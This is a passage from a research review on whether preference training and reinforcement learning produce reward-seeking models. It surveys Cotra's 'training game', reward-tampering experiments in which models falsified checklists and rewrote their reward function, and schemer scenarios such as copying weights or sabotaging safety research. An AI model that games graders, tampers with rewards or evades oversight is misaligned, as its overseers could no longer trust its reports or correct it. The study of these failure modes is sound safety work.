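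Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (2022) follows a fictional company, Magma, as it trains a model called Alex with reinforcement learning on a wide range of tasks, from mathematics and games to software and business advice. Human judgment is central to the training, but Cotra counts automatic scores as part of the same system because evaluators may simply adopt them. Someone judging how well Alex plays a game may use the final score, much as a boss may judge an employee by sales figures. Pleasing a person and passing an automatic check are therefore the same kind of task for Alex from the start.

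Cotra expects this training to push Alex into "playing the training game", which means making its behavior look as desirable as possible to the researchers while knowingly disregarding their intent whenever it conflicts with reward. She expects this because evaluators make mistakes. If the Catholic Church had trained Alex in the 1400s, for example, Alex would have earned more reward by hiding a discovery that the Earth orbits the Sun.

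Suppose raters judge 980 of 1,000 answers correctly and get 20 wrong in ways that a model could foresee. An honest model and a model that writes whatever raters will approve earn the same reward on the 980, so those updates favor neither. On the other 20, the honest answer loses, and each update makes honest answers a little less likely. Cotra's claim that training gives Alex an incentive to play the game means only that playing it would earn more reward. Cotra also thinks training would produce that behavior, but that is a separate claim.

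Cotra thinks better evaluators would not help much. The *Appendices* to the essay consider a plan in which Alex answers questions from people who believe the Earth is flat, while better-informed people grade its honesty. After many rounds with increasingly capable graders, Alex might learn to be honest with everyone. Cotra instead expects Alex to infer that Magma can only hire graders up to a certain level, and to tailor its answers to the best of them. Cotra also expects that if Magma discovered misconduct and lowered old rewards, Alex would aim for the reward as it stood after all corrections.

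The same appendices contain the best argument for a single rule. Cotra recalls an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a gem, always yellow, from a maze. When it later met both gems and yellow objects, it went for the yellow objects. Gems of many colors would probably have taught it to look for the shape, the only constant feature. Some researchers hope that varied raters would work the same way, with their biases canceling out until only honesty remained. Cotra replies that Alex would still know that people were training it and would still try to maximize reward. Cotra also expects varied tasks to favor working out how to get reward over relying on fixed habits, as Gwern's moving payout does. If this is right, a model trained with varied evaluators would learn about evaluators in general.

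Cotra's argument differs from the view that pleasing comes first and widens later. Alex gets human and automatic rewards together, and Cotra suggests that it might settle on maximizing reward almost at once, without developing another goal first, since it will already have read many papers on reinforcement learning. Cotra also treats the things a reward-seeker might want, from the stored number to people's good opinion, as nearly interchangeable, because a powerful enough Alex could secure any of them by taking control. But the differences between them matter for telling the targets apart, since a model that wants people's good opinion is still trying to please people.

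Simplicity is also an unreliable guide. "Do what will be marked highly" is short to state, but a model can follow it only by predicting the marks in every case, while a habit needs no prediction. "Do what this person wants" is just as short and fits most of preference training equally well. Cotra puts the burden of proof on anyone who expects a capable model to pass up reward. In Cotra's view, they are claiming to know a particular way in which training falls short, and such claims would need to come true repeatedly. For example, researchers might show that a model can recognize red, reward it for approaching red objects, and correctly forecast that it will approach purple ones instead.

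### From flattery to the reward function

Cotra thought that experiments on 2022 models would reveal little, because those models lacked the creativity and self-knowledge to play the training game. Two years later, Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic ran the main early test of whether flattery can lead to reward tampering. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), they trained models on a sequence of tasks that rewarded increasingly serious dishonesty, then checked whether the models would go one step further on their own. McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues (2024), in *Honesty to Subterfuge*, reran the sequence with nearly the same prompts and described every task.

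| Task | What the user asks for | What earns a high reward |
|---|---|---|
| Political sycophancy | An answer to a multiple-choice question, after describing their own views | The answer that matches those views |
| Tool-use flattery | A rating from 1 to 5 for bad poems meant for a graduate school application | A rating of 3 or more |
| Nudged rubric modification | Confirmation that a checklist is complete, when it isn't; a note on the list warns that the user will double-check | Claiming that the list is complete |
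| Insubordinate rubric modification | The same, without the note | The same |
| Reward tampering | The number of training episodes so far, which no file contains | Rewriting the reward function so that it returns a higher number |

Denison and colleagues began with models that developers had trained to be helpful but not harmless. For each of the first four tasks, they collected many attempts, kept those that scored above a threshold and finetuned the model on them before moving to the next task. They never trained on the fifth. In the rerun's prompts, the researchers told the model that it was undergoing RLHF and that a preference model scored its answers from about −5 to 15. They also told it where to find the code for its training environment and that nobody scoring it could see its private reasoning.

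Some of the models trained by Denison and colleagues did rewrite their reward function, in the 8 of 33,000 trials that Turner cites, or about one in 4,000. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reports that neither retraining the models on honest behavior nor training them for harmlessness eliminated the tampering. This finding is weak because the counts are so low that a fall from eight cases to four would be hard to tell from chance. McKee-Reid and colleagues report similar results from a more realistic version of the sequence, which also rewarded helpful, honest and harmless answers.

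The rerun used GPT-4o-mini, which OpenAI had already trained to be honest and harmless. McKee-Reid and colleagues ran the sequence three times with the original method and saw no reward tampering. Two runs stopped after the flattery task because the model then produced fewer than ten false checklist reports, too few to train on. In the third, it produced 19, and after finetuning on those it produced 342 false reports on the checklist without the warning note. The original model had produced none on that checklist in 10,000 attempts.

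The jump from 19 to 342 is between two tasks that differ only by a comment at the top of a file. The step from flattering a poet to falsifying a checklist matters more for the view that learning to please widens into seeking reward, and two of the three runs did not get past it. The amount of training may have played a part, since the run that did had trained on 59 examples of flattery and the other two on 20 and 10.

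McKee-Reid and colleagues then changed how they collected training examples, showing the model its reward after each attempt and letting it reflect and try again, up to five attempts in all. The finetuned model now tampered with its reward function in two of three runs, though very rarely, and it saw no rewards during this final test. In one case it reasoned privately that the change would "trick the oversight into giving me a higher score". Even without finetuning, reflection led GPT-4o-mini to falsify the checklist without the note in 2% of its series of attempts, and the rate reached 97% among more capable models. But reflection alone never led GPT-4o or GPT-4o-mini to tamper with the reward function.

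These results resemble Gwern's lever example more than flattery gradually widening into reward-seeking. In the runs that reached tampering, the model had trained on attempts in which it read its own reward and adjusted to it, as Gwern's second network does. The comparison is only suggestive, because the researchers used one small model and a few runs.

### Pleasing the user, exploiting the task or pursuing reward

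In the first four tasks, the dishonest answer is the one the user hopes for. The poet warns that a low rating would be very upsetting. The person with the checklist has no time to check it and says that restarting the experiment would be expensive. A model that tried only to please its user could pass all four. In the fifth task, rewriting the reward function does nothing for the user, who wants to know the number of episodes. A model trying to please that user would apologize or make up a number.

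The tampering could still come from a habit. In the checklist tasks, the model writes a favorable value into a file in the folder that holds its training environment, and in the fifth task, the reward function sits in a folder of the same name. A model that had learned to look through folders with that name and change whatever looked unfavorable would sometimes change the reward function without seeking reward.

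The private reasoning about a higher score suggests the opposite, but the researchers had put reward into the prompt themselves, and Turner warns that a model may talk about reward without wanting it. Some of the other cheating looked more like confused helpfulness. A model sometimes tried to finish the remaining checklist items even though the user had said it was too late, which Denison and colleagues had also noticed.

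Researchers draw different conclusions from the low rate of tampering. Turner argues that the reward function was clearly broken but the model almost never changed it, as one would expect if the system did not care about its reward signal. Denison and colleagues emphasized that training on flattery and other easy forms of cheating had carried over to much worse ones. They had speculated that falsifying checklists and tampering with rewards might be too complex for a model to discover through exploration, which would help explain why both are rare. Uuk and colleagues likewise say the low rate shows that the behavior seldom arises spontaneously, not that models are incapable of it. They rate the evidence for reward hacking "weakly plausible", partly because ordinary training may never resemble the artificial sequence of tasks.

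The low success rate may understate how often the model tried to tamper, because the rerun made tampering difficult. The model had no text editor and had to make its changes with a few basic commands, and it also had to alter a second file that tested whether anyone had changed the reward function. Even so, a model that had learned to do whatever scores highly should have taken such an obvious opportunity far more often than once in 4,000 trials. The models in this experiment had learned something that occasionally led to tampering, but they were far from having reward as their main aim.

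Later experiments trained models to hack coding tasks and looked for wider effects. In OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), models that had learned to hack showed no misalignment on the main test, although an internal feature that the researchers associate with a toxic persona became more active in GPT-4o. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) reports that models trained to reward hack sided with the grader more than the original models did, across four sets of coding tasks. This supports the claim that exploiting tasks can make a model care more about what graders reward, and it is stronger evidence than the tampering rate. But because the training started with hacking, it is still unclear whether learning to please people has the same effect.

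### The person in the conversation or whoever does the scoring

Learning to please can widen into reward-seeking only if the model learns to please whoever evaluates it, rather than the person it is talking to. Most preference training cannot separate these targets, because raters usually judge answers on the user's behalf. Refusals are an exception, since raters may reward a model for refusing to help with a crime even when the user dislikes the refusal. Learning to refuse in such cases is consistent with the wider target, but the model may have learned only to refuse certain requests.

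Models can learn to respond to a description of their evaluator. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) added labels to the training prompts that described how the answers would be evaluated. In a test of bias, the trained model followed the labels more closely than a control model trained with shuffled labels, and it did best under a label it had not seen in training. This shows that a model can apply what it learned about some evaluators to a new one. But the researchers built the link between evaluator descriptions and answers into the training, and ordinary preference training rarely includes such descriptions.

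A fair test would therefore use a model straight after preference training, before any outcome-based reinforcement learning. Researchers would lead it to believe that someone other than the user scores its answers and has different tastes, then see whose tastes it follows. They should include scorers unlike any in its training, especially an automatic test, because under this view the tendency should extend from people to test suites. They should also run the same test on a copy that had learned to answer as an assistant but had not gone through preference training. If both models favored the scorer equally, the tendency would have come from the training text or the example conversations rather than from preference training.

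## The view that outcome-based training selects for reward-seeking

A model could also become a reward-seeker without learning anything relevant from preference training. If it sometimes thinks about its grader, for whatever reason, and scores higher when it does, outcome-based reinforcement learning would make such thinking more common. On this view, the result depends on how often the model thinks about reward at the start, how much it gains from it, and whether the gain carries over across tasks.

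In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, Mallen and Shlegeris (2025) set out the general form of this argument, which they describe as mostly a repackaging of existing ideas. Some people predict that powerful models will pursue reward, some that training will leave them with many context-dependent habits, and some that they will have almost arbitrary long-term goals. Mallen and Shlegeris point out that these predictions are all justified by the claim that a model with the predicted motive would behave in ways that reinforcement learning rewards.

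### How a pattern of thought gains influence

In the behavioral selection model, a cognitive pattern is a computation inside the AI that influences its actions, such as Turner's trash-grabbing routine. A pattern has a lot of influence if the AI would act quite differently without it in many situations. Reinforcement learning rewards behavior, so a pattern gains influence when it causes behavior that training strengthens.

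Mallen and Shlegeris define a motivation as a pattern that favors actions it believes will bring about some result. The definition is broad enough to include a drive to close every open bracket in a program. They use the word to predict behavior and do not claim that anything inside the AI looks like a motive or a belief.

Their prediction combines a motivation's fitness, meaning how much the behavior it causes leads training to strengthen it, with its prior likelihood, which covers everything else that affects whether it forms. This resembles Bayesian reasoning, where a hypothesis needs both some initial plausibility and a good fit with the evidence. Turner's essay was mainly about prior likelihood, because it focused on which thoughts are there for reward to strengthen. Cotra's argument that Alex would get more reward by playing the training game was mainly about fitness.

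### Motives on the coding agent's causal graph

Mallen and Shlegeris draw a causal graph for a coding agent whose reward on each task is the number of test cases it passes plus a score from a reward model. The agent's code affects both parts of the reward. The reward determines how much influence the pattern responsible for the code will have in deployment, when the model does useful work. That influence can lead to further results, such as long-term power or, in their example, a great many paperclips. The training system also writes the reward to a log file, which has no further effect.

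One judges how fit a motivation is by finding its goal on the graph and asking whether pursuing that goal would increase the pattern's influence. Suppose a task has ten tests worth one point each, one of them wrong, and the reward model awards up to five more points for tidy, well-explained code. An agent that cares only about the correct tests earns nine points, plus whatever the reward model adds. An agent that cares about reward also writes a special case for the wrong test and polishes its explanation, and can earn 15.

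An agent that wants a high number in the log file may edit the file if it can. This earns no reward, because the training algorithm never reads the log. If the agent cannot edit the file, it can raise the number only by writing code that scores well, and training then strengthens this motivation as much as it would a motivation to earn reward. So a goal that merely accompanies reward can do very well in training, as long as the agent can achieve it only by earning reward.

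Approval can be a goal of this kind. Mallen and Shlegeris note that if a pattern's influence tends to rise when developers say good things about the model, seeking praise will usually increase that influence. In the coding example, the reward model stands in for people's approval. An agent that wanted only approval would collect the reward model's five points and neglect the tests whenever the two conflicted. Training therefore selects for approval-seeking only to the extent that approval determines reward or correlates with it.

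### Fitness-seekers, schemers and mixtures of drives

Mallen and Shlegeris identify three families of motivation that could earn the maximum reward on this graph. One family is fitness-seekers, which pursue their own influence in deployment or something that leads to it almost directly, such as reward. Reward-seekers are the best-known example.

Schemers, which Carlsmith and Cotra have described, have goals further along the graph that influence in deployment would help them reach. Their goals can depend on context. Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model, has schemed on behalf of animal welfare in some situations and harmlessness in others, though it rarely schemes. Schemers may also fall slightly short of maximum fitness. For example, a schemer might try to copy its own weights out of the company's computers, do deliberately poor work on safety research, or mistake a test for a real opportunity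 and lose its influence when developers retrain it.

The third family, which Mallen and Shlegeris call kludges, consists of mixtures of narrower drives that together produce high reward. A coding agent might have one drive to pass tests, another to write special cases for wrong tests, and a third to write what the reward model scores highly, without ever thinking about reward. Some of these drives may operate only in certain contexts. Researchers at Anthropic found a model that pursued reward hacking when coding but behaved well in chats.

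Mallen and Shlegeris, like Cotra, think that training on varied tasks favors a general motivation over a mixture of drives. When the model has no drive suited to a task but can tell what would score well, acting on that knowledge earns reward, which strengthens the general motivation behind the action. They compare this with text prediction, in which a language model learns rules that apply across many documents because each of those documents strengthens them.

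But if developers use only a few reward functions, such as one reward model and one kind of test suite, a model could earn the maximum reward with a separate drive for each. It could seek approval in conversation and try to pass tests in code, without a general aim of getting reward.

Outcome-based training usually favors all three families over the motivations developers intend because, as Cotra argued, evaluators make mistakes. Developers can correct the reward, or change the training instructions so that the rewarded behavior no longer counts as disobedience, a technique called inoculation prompting.

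Training can also change a model's beliefs instead of its motives. Mallen and Shlegeris describe an aligned model that gets a lower reward because it refuses to hardcode the answer to an incorrect test. The update might make the model want to hardcode answers, or it might teach the model that developers want hardcoded answers. In the second case, the model would still be trying to please the developers, but it would behave like a reward-seeker unless they convinced it that they did not want hardcoded answers.

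### Reward among its neighbors

In *Fitness-Seekers* (2026), published by the AI safety organization Redwood Research, Mallen argues that anyone who finds reward-seekers plausible should find several similar motivations plausible too. A reward-seeker, as usually described, wants a high reward on the current episode, which Mallen takes to include every action that shares a reward with the current one. If a model writes code and then earns a separate reward for admitting mistakes in it, the admission is a separate episode.

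A model might care instead about the return on its current action, meaning the sum of the rewards that follow it:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

Here r is the reward at each step, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. Developers of language models usually give a single reward at the end of an episode. Without discounting, every action then has the same return, so the two motivations lead to the same behavior. They can lead to different behavior if rewards arrive at several points. Suppose a model gets 1 when its tests pass and 0.5 for a later summary, with γ equal to 1. An action before the tests has a return of 1.5 if both go well, and an action after them has a return of at most 0.5. After the tests, a model that cared only about the return of its current action would have no reason to protect the reward it had already received.

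A related type is the influence-seeker, which seeks to be the model, or the part of a model, that acts in deployment. Mallen contrasts it with the reward-seeker using what researchers call an honest test, in which developers truthfully offer the model a high reward, in an isolated setting, for doing something harmful or useless. A reward-seeker should accept if it believes the offer, even though the developers will probably train the behavior away afterward. An influence-seeker would refuse to protect its chance of deployment. Developers who repeatedly train against models that accept such offers might therefore end up with influence-seekers, which are much harder to notice.

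Two more of Mallen's examples lie between approval-seeking and reward-seeking. In one, a model thinks of itself as a helpful assistant, but training has convinced it that users want whatever earns reward. It acts mostly like a reward-seeker, although it might behave better if someone persuaded it that the user wanted something else. In the other, a model wants everything to look good to its developers so that they never see a reason to fix it. This is a form of approval-seeking, but the model seeks approval from its developers rather than from the users it is working for.

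Mallen thinks fitness-seekers are far from certain to arise and that, if they do, nothing makes reward-seekers especially likely among them. A model that reasons about scoring well may therefore have one of several aims, and training with a single reward at the end of each episode does little to favor one over another.

### What makes a motive likely to form

Prior likelihood matters because training does not fully maximize reward. Mallen and Shlegeris think many current models finish reinforcement learning without certain reward hacks because they never tried them. Such models stay closer to the behavior they learned from text.

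A single goal that applies everywhere may take fewer parameters to represent than a long list of drives, which favors fitness-seekers and schemers. There are far more long-term goals that lead to scheming than versions of fitness-seeking, which favors schemers. One commenter objected that counting possible goals proves nothing without an account of which ones neural networks tend to learn. Speed favors narrow drives most, then fitness-seekers, then schemers, which must also reason about the distant future.

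A schemer may turn into a reward-seeker. If it never has to do anything in training except earn reward, the rest of its reasoning goes unused and may fade. The motives developers intend may also have a high prior likelihood, since developers describe them to the model and the training text describes many people who have them.

Mallen and Shlegeris acknowledge that their model would be of little use if the order of events in training matters a great deal. For example, an AI that gets caught using a crude hack early on might never try a subtler version that would have earned more reward. A reader added that the model leaves out the effect of an AI reflecting on its own motives, which this reader expects to be among the main influences on powerful AIs.

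### An equation for the chance of thinking about reward

*Physics of RL* (2026) turns the selection argument into a small set of equations. It sorts each attempt at a task by whether the model reasons about wanting reward and acts accordingly. This covers reasoning about what the grader wants, what will change the model's weights, or what number sits in some memory location, so it doesn't distinguish terminal from instrumental reward-seeking. Let p be the chance of an attempt with such reasoning, S₁ the average reward of those attempts, and S₀ the average reward of the others. The expected reward is then

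$$J = p\,S_1 + (1-p)\,S_0$$

Since p has to stay between 0 and 1, the model writes it as the logistic function of an unrestricted number z, which training adjusts. J changes with p at the rate S₁ − S₀, and p changes with z at the rate p(1 − p). Following the gradient of J uphill therefore gives

$$\frac{dz}{dt} = a\,p(1-p)(S_1 - S_0)$$

where a is a constant that sets how fast this tendency learns. *Physics of RL* calls S₁ − S₀ the skill gap. If reasoning about reward helps, the gap is positive and p rises. If it hurts, p falls. The factor p(1 − p) is small when p is close to 0, because training can hardly strengthen something the model almost never does.

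If the skill gap stays at 0.2 and a is 1, the first push on z is 0.01 × 0.99 × 0.2, or 0.00198, when p starts at 0.01. When p starts at 0.0001, the first push is about 0.00002, 99 times smaller. Solving the equation also gives the time until half of all attempts involve reasoning about reward.

| Starting p | First push on z | Time until p reaches one half |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.00002 | about 50,100 |
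| 0.01 | 0.00198 | about 541 |
| 0.1 | 0.018 | about 66 |

The units of time are arbitrary, so only the ratios are meaningful. A model that starts at one attempt in 10,000 takes about 93 times as long as one that starts at one in 100.

In practice the gap would not stay fixed, because the model also gets better at the task. *Physics of RL* therefore lets both skills improve, each in proportion to how often the model uses it. It calls S₀ the local skill, since it consists of habits that may work on only one kind of task. If each skill is also a logistic function of an adjustable number, s₁ or s₀, the same gradient gives

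$$\frac{ds_1}{dt} = b_1\,p\,S_1(1-S_1), \qquad \frac{ds_0}{dt} = b_0\,(1-p)\,S_0(1-S_0)$$

where b₁ and b₀ set how fast the two skills learn.

This gives ordinary habits a large advantage. Suppose S₀ starts at 0.6, S₁ at 0.8 and p at 0.01, with all the learning rates equal to 1. Almost all attempts then train the habits, which close the gap between S₀ and S₁ after about 5 units of time, whereas p would need 541 to reach one half. By the time the gap closes, p has risen only from 1% to about 1.004%. On a single task, reward-seeking wins only if it has a head start and habits are learned slowly, or if it is learned so fast that it overtakes them.

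### Why many environments could tip the balance

Models train in many environments, each a kind of task with its own way of scoring, and *Physics of RL* allows for training in one to affect behavior in another. Reasoning about the grader in one environment may make the model more likely to do so in others, and may also make it better at it there. Habits may transfer too, though perhaps less.

In the simplest version, all the environments are alike and affect one another equally. The equations are then the same as for a single environment, except that the learning rates grow with the number of environments. If reasoning about reward transfers well and habits hardly transfer, each new environment speeds up only the learning of reward reasoning. *Physics of RL* defines the critical diversity as the smallest number of environments at which the trained model reasons about reward more often than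 some threshold. In its simulations, the critical diversity rises as the starting p falls, and the relationship is nearly a straight line on a log-log plot.

The example above shows where this line comes from, though *Physics of RL* does not make this calculation. Suppose reasoning about reward transfers perfectly and habits do not transfer at all, so that N environments multiply the push on z by N. For simplicity, hold S₁ at 0.8 and say that reward-seeking wins if p reaches 0.5 before habits close the gap. A model starting at p = 0.01 then needs about 243 environments, and one starting at 0.0001 needs about 23,700. A starting chance 100 times smaller therefore requires nearly 100 times as many environments. The exact numbers depend entirely on the assumed rates.

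*Physics of RL* also simulates environments with randomly drawn learning rates and starting skills, each placed at a point in an abstract space where nearby environments transfer more to each other. Reward-seeking still increases with diversity if it gives an advantage on average and transfers at least as well as the habits do. *Physics of RL* warns against taking the details seriously and presents its main result, that more diverse reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely, as a hypothesis.

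### Selection among dispositions installed beforehand

Experiments on small language models show that reinforcement learning can select among dispositions in roughly this way. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) first finetuned Google's Gemma 3 1B on 1,500 transcripts so that it answered as one of two characters, each about half the time. "Alice" correctly answered multiple-choice questions labeled A and refused those labeled B. "Bob" did the opposite. The questions were identical apart from their labels.

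The researchers then ran reinforcement learning on 480 questions with label A, rewarding only correct answers. The model came to answer as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy on label A rose from 40% to 63%, while its accuracy on label B fell from 40% to zero, although it could still solve the questions. Reinforcement learning on label B had the opposite effect.

A second experiment bears more directly on general and narrow motives. Barzdukas and colleagues installed 20 characters, each of which answered questions under three of six labels. They rewarded correct answers under three of the labels, and the one character that answered under all three took over completely. A motive that works in every setting should beat motives that work only in some settings in the same way. But each character had a name and a fixed set of labels, whereas an ordinary model could combine a habit for one label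 with a habit for another, as a mixture of narrow drives would.

Barzdukas and colleagues also proved two results about a simplified model in which training changes only how often each disposition appears. The model's preference for a disposition changes in proportion to the disposition's frequency times the difference between its reward and the average reward. With two dispositions, this product is p(1 − p)(S₁ − S₀), as in *Physics of RL*. In the long run, the frequency of every disposition that earns less than the highest reward approaches zero. Among dispositions tied for the highest reward, whichever starts out more common increases its lead.

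In *Physics of RL*, a motive's starting probability mostly affects the speed of learning, but when two motives tie for the highest reward, it also determines which one becomes more common. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* (2026), from the alignment research group Geodesic, simulates two ways of thinking that succeed equally often in training but lead to different behavior outside it. Runs that start with different shares of the two look identical throughout training, but only the run that starts with mostly aligned thinking leads to good behavior afterwards.

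Geodesic also simulates a model that can solve 80% of its tasks honestly and all of them by cheating. Suppose it starts with 20% honest solutions, 2% hacks and 78% failures, for an average reward of 0.18. The push toward honest solutions is 0.2 × (0.8 − 0.18), about 0.124, and the push toward hacks is 0.02 × (1 − 0.18), about 0.016. The model learns to solve tasks honestly first because it started with more honest solutions. But hacking earns more, and in this setup enough further training always produces it. When Geodesic simulated training on small batches of samples, runs from the same starting point sometimes ended up with different solutions because of luck in the first few steps.

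Geodesic stresses that toy models do not prove that large models behave this way. Riché, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) start from the same idea in *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety*. They argue that a reward signal constrains what a model does much more than why it does it, so developers could influence which motives the model tries out during reinforcement learning without preventing it from earning high rewards. They acknowledge that strong training might get around such efforts, and that a model might learn to describe good intentions while something else drives its behavior.

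### Two ways preference training could prepare for reward-seeking

The following application to preference training is an inference from the equations, and neither Mallen and Shlegeris nor *Physics of RL* makes it. Approval-seeking could raise the starting value of p, because a model in the habit of thinking about what its reader hopes to hear may more readily wonder what a test suite checks. Rater modeling could raise S₁, because a model that is good at predicting evaluators gains more when it thinks about one. Preference training could thus be a precursor to reward-seeking by instilling a disposition, a capability, or both.

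Skill at predicting the grader helps determine whether training raises or lowers p, the probability that the model reasons about the grader. If that reasoning lowers the score, p falls no matter how often the model does it at first, unless the skill improves quickly. The model's initial disposition to reason about the grader mainly affects how fast p changes, and it can affect that speed far more than skill can. If ordinary habits earn 0.6 out of a possible 1 and reasoning about the grader earns 0.2 more, perfect prediction could raise that gap to 0.4 at most, which doubles the push on p. Raising p from 0.0001 to 0.01 multiplies the push by 99.

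On this view, a model that predicts evaluators well but rarely thinks about them would change slowly at first but could still become a reward-seeker with enough training. A model that is eager to please but misjudges what graders want would often think about them at first and might lose the habit. At the start of outcome-based reinforcement learning, researchers could count how often a model reasons about its grader and compare its scores with and without such reasoning. A simple comparison could mislead, because a model may think about its grader mostly on hard tasks, where it would score lower anyway.

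Skill at predicting raters may also help little with test suites. In the working-days example, the model in the second row of the table knew that raters like confident explanations, but this did not help with two tests that only checked for 5 and 10. If preference training mainly teaches what people like, it will raise S₁ much more on tasks with human or model judges than on tasks with automatic checks.

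Approval-seeking could compete with reward-seeking. Suppose that 10% of a model's attempts involve thinking about what the user wants and 0.1% involve thinking about the grader. Both kinds of thinking earn 0.8 on average, and the remaining attempts earn 0.6. Training then pushes 100 times harder toward thinking about the user, and by the result Barzdukas and colleagues proved, the lead of this kind of thinking over thinking about the grader keeps growing. Preference training would therefore slow the growth of reward-seeking for as long as pleasing the user scored just as well. Only tasks where pleasing the user and satisfying the grader required different responses would change this.

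### Habits, effort and transfer

The behavioral selection argument is weakest where narrow habits are easy to learn and score well enough. In the calculation for a single environment, habits close the gap long before reasoning about reward becomes common. Training still favors habits across many environments if they transfer as well as reasoning about reward does, or if a few habits cover all the ways that developers score tasks. For example, a training run with thousands of coding problems but only one kind of test suite would be much less diverse than the number of problems suggests.

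Reasoning about reward also takes effort. *Physics of RL* includes no cost for it, and a commenter thought it should. A cost can be added to the equation by subtracting an amount k from S₁:

$$\frac{dz}{dt} = a\,p(1-p)(S_1 - k - S_0)$$

If the gap is 0.2 and the extra reasoning lowers reward by 0.05, the push shrinks by a quarter. Once habits come within 0.05 of S₁, the push turns negative and training begins to discourage reasoning about reward, even though that reasoning still earns slightly more on the task itself. A penalty on long answers would lower reward in this way, but without one the extra reasoning may hardly lower it at all.

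The same commenter noted that reward-seeking may depend on the skills it supposedly replaces. Knowing which dates the tests cover does not help a model that cannot write the function. If reasoning about the grader adds little to the underlying skill, the model gains more by improving that skill. *Physics of RL* considers a variant in which reward-seeking attempts benefit from better habits but habits do not benefit from reward-seeking, and predicts that it would produce reward-seeking more easily. Which effect is stronger probably depends on how much a task rewards knowledge of its grader, and a flawed test suite rewards it far more than a thorough one.

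The conclusion about diversity depends mainly on transfer. *Physics of RL* represents the tendency to reason about reward in each environment as a single number and assumes that raising it in one environment raises it in the others. But a model that learns to look for weak unit tests may not think about the grader at all when it proves a theorem. As the commenter pointed out, arithmetic also transfers widely, so wide transfer is not unique to reward-seeking. Diversity would benefit careful reading of the task, checking one's own work and thinking about what the user needs in the same way.

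*Physics of RL* proposes studying these questions in small model organisms, because existing training runs change too many things at once and probably can't settle them. Researchers would choose environments where reasoning about reward is known to help, then finetune a model until it reasons this way often enough for a short training run to strengthen the behavior. They would then train on one environment at a time and measure how much the reasoning and the skill carry over to the others. If the paper's theory is right, training on many environments at once should produce reward-seeking even in models that are initially less likely to reason about reward.

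## What preference training installs

On the selection view, outcome-based reinforcement learning strengthens what a model has already learned, so it matters what preference training taught it. The model may have absorbed its raters' tastes and write confident or agreeable answers without representing any rater. It may have learned approval-seeking, a general disposition to please. Or it may have learned rater modeling, which gives it a usable model of the evaluator. One model could have learned some of each.

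Nobody can tell approval-seeking, rater modeling and reward-seeking apart while the evaluator stays the same. Suppose raters have always preferred long, confident answers. The model then reads that the reward model now favors short answers that admit doubt, or it meets a new evaluator who asks for such answers.

| What the model learned | It reads that the reward model's taste has changed | A new evaluator appears and states its tastes |
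|---|---|---|
| Absorbed tastes | Keeps writing long, confident answers until more training changes the habit | Keeps writing long, confident answers |
| Disposition to please | Writes short answers, if it counts the reward model among those it should please | Writes short answers |
| Usable model of the evaluator | Can forecast that short answers will score higher, and may or may not write them | Can forecast the new scores if its knowledge covers evaluators in general |

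In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) call a model X-sycophantic if it acts in the ways it thinks X prefers, where X can be one person, users in general or a reward model. A model that only repeats what scored well during training does not qualify, because it would ignore a newly announced preference. The definition requires both a disposition to follow X's preferences and some model of X, and most sycophancy experiments test for neither.

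### What raters reward

The usual account attributes sycophancy to the raters. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known support for this account. It tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, all trained on human feedback. The assistants praised an argument more when the user claimed to like it and criticized it more when the user claimed to dislike it. When a user responded to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. When a user suggested a wrong answer and added "but I'm really not sure", accuracy fell by up to 27%.

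"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" (Sharma et al., 2023) examined whether raters had encouraged sycophancy, using 15,000 pairs of answers from a public Anthropic dataset in which crowdworkers had chosen the more helpful answer. GPT-4 compared each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, more assertive or closer to the user's beliefs. A logistic regression on those features alone correctly predicted the crowdworkers' choices for 71.3% of new pairs, about as often as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

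No single feature changed the chance that crowdworkers preferred an answer by more than about six percentage points, for example from 50% to 56%. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the top one. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be preferred. The crowdworkers therefore had a mild preference for agreement, along with several other preferences, some of which worked against it.

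The effect of training on such a mixture is hard to predict. When Sharma and colleagues optimized answers against the reward model Anthropic used for Claude 2, some forms of sycophancy rose while others fell. They also tried best-of-N sampling, in which a model writes N answers and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. The chosen answers were less truthful than those the same reward model picked when it was first given a dialogue in which the user explicitly asked for the truth. So the reward model could identify truthful answers better than its ordinary scores suggested.

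Agreement is often correct. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) count it as sycophantic only when the user's claim calls for correction or qualification. They graded answers from three sets of human preference data and measured how often the winning answer was more agreeable than the losing one, minus how often it was less agreeable.

| Gap, in percentage points | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
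|---|---|---|---|
| Who judged | Crowdworkers in the role of the user | Users of an open website | Annotators in five countries |
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Sharma and colleagues used the HH-RLHF dataset. In all three datasets, the most common result was a tie. The gaps are often largest where agreeing is right, but Chatbot Arena users also clearly favored answers that endorsed their bad moral judgments. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that it is too simple to say that people teach models to flatter because people like agreement. They add that a dataset full of valid claims could reward agreement for good reasons and still teach a model to associate agreement with reward in general.

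### When training amplifies a taste for agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when optimizing against a reward model makes a model agree with false beliefs more often than it did before. They start from the usual RLHF objective, including the penalty for straying from the starting model. If training could reach the ideal solution, the new probability of each answer would be

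$$\pi_\beta(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}}{Z(x)}$$

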